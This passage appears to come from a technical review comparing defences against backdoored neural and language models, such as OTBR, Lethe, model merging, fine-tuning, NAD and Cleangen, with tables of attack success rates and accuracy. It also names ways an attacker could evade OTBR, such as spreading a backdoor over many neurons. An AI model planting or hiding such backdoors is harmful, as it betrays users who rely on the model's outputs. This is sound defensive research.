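Unlike in the *Lethe* experiments, the backdoor-free model here is too inaccurate to use on its own, at 62%. Merging raises its accuracy by 27 points and brings back little of the backdoor. The alignment step is essential, because merging without it still left BadNets with an attack success rate of 81%.

Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the ASR falls below 20% and accuracy falls by less than 10 points. OTBR, which needs no data, succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset and lowered accuracy by three points on average. ANP, the next best method, succeeded in 10, even though it had 5% of the clean training data. The only other method that needs no data succeeded in two.

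These tests all use ordinary attacks on one convolutional network, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. OTBR relies on a correlation between how neurons respond when the model unlearns noise and how they respond when it unlearns poisoned images. An attacker could try to train a model in which this correlation is weak or the backdoor is spread over many neurons. Deleting neurons also may not help against an inherent trigger.

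### Is merging better than using the clean model alone?

The four methods ask for quite different things.

| Method | Clean data | Computing | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing | 64 examples, more for harder tasks | A short fine-tuning run for each reserve ratio tried | Base model and examples |
| Information conflict | About 10% of the training set | LoRA training and a merge | Base model, data and GPT-3.5, which writes text for the prompts |
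| *Lethe* | About 10% of the training set, or synthetic examples | 19 to 34 minutes for Llama 2 | Base model, data and WordNet |
| OTBR | None | A few unlearning steps and the alignment | That noise reveals the backdoored neurons |

A defender with clean data could also fine-tune the suspect model on it. The next table compares this approach with *Lethe* for Llama 2 on SST-2. All values are percentages. Fine-pruning and NAD use 10% of the clean data, as *Lethe* does. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and then trains the original to imitate the copy's attention patterns.

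| Method | CBA: ASR | CBA: accuracy | Other four attacks: ASR | Other four attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 94.1 | 3.3 | 90.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 33.2 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 77.4 |
| NAD | 12.9 | 85.9 | 40.4 | 76.5 |
| *Lethe* | 6.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 | 79.5 |

*Lethe* is much better than the two methods that had the same amount of data. Plain fine-tuning had no effect on CBA's two-part trigger. But against the other four attacks, it removed nearly as much of the backdoor as *Lethe* did and produced a model 11 points more accurate than *Lethe*'s. Fine-tuning also took about seven times as long as *Lethe* in the timed tests, so it may have used more data.

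The clean model alone is the harder baseline for *Lethe* to beat. In the 2024 experiment above, the clean partner had an ASR of 6% and an accuracy of 93%. The merged model had an ASR of 8% and an accuracy of 92%, slightly worse on both counts, so the customer gained nothing from the computing power used for the merge.

For some attacks, the merged model may be less accurate than the clean model alone. On the Emotion dataset, the Llama 2 models that *Lethe* repaired after BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT were only 82% to 84% accurate. If the clean model was about as accurate as the one in the 2024 experiment, the merged models were roughly ten percentage points less accurate than it was.

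A clean model can also protect a suspect one without being merged with it. As the suspect model writes, Cleangen replaces words to which it gives a much higher probability than the clean model does. Chen and colleagues ran Cleangen with the same clean models as *Lethe*. Across the nine chat tests, mean ASR was 9.9% for Cleangen and 4.8% for *Lethe*, but almost all of the difference came from DTBA on GPT2-XL. On the other eight tests, the means were 4.6% for Cleangen and 4.3% for *Lethe*. Cleangen has to run both models for every answer, while a merged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

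The case for merging is strongest where the trusted model is weak, as with Fine-mixing on 64 examples and OTBR's pruned copy. Guided Module Substitution likewise helped most when its proxy was poor at the task. The *Lethe* scenario could also include such cases, such as a specialised skill that takes the company's full dataset to learn. But on Emotion, a clean model trained on a tenth of the data was as accurate as the one trained on all of it, so the customer had little reason to keep the suspect model.
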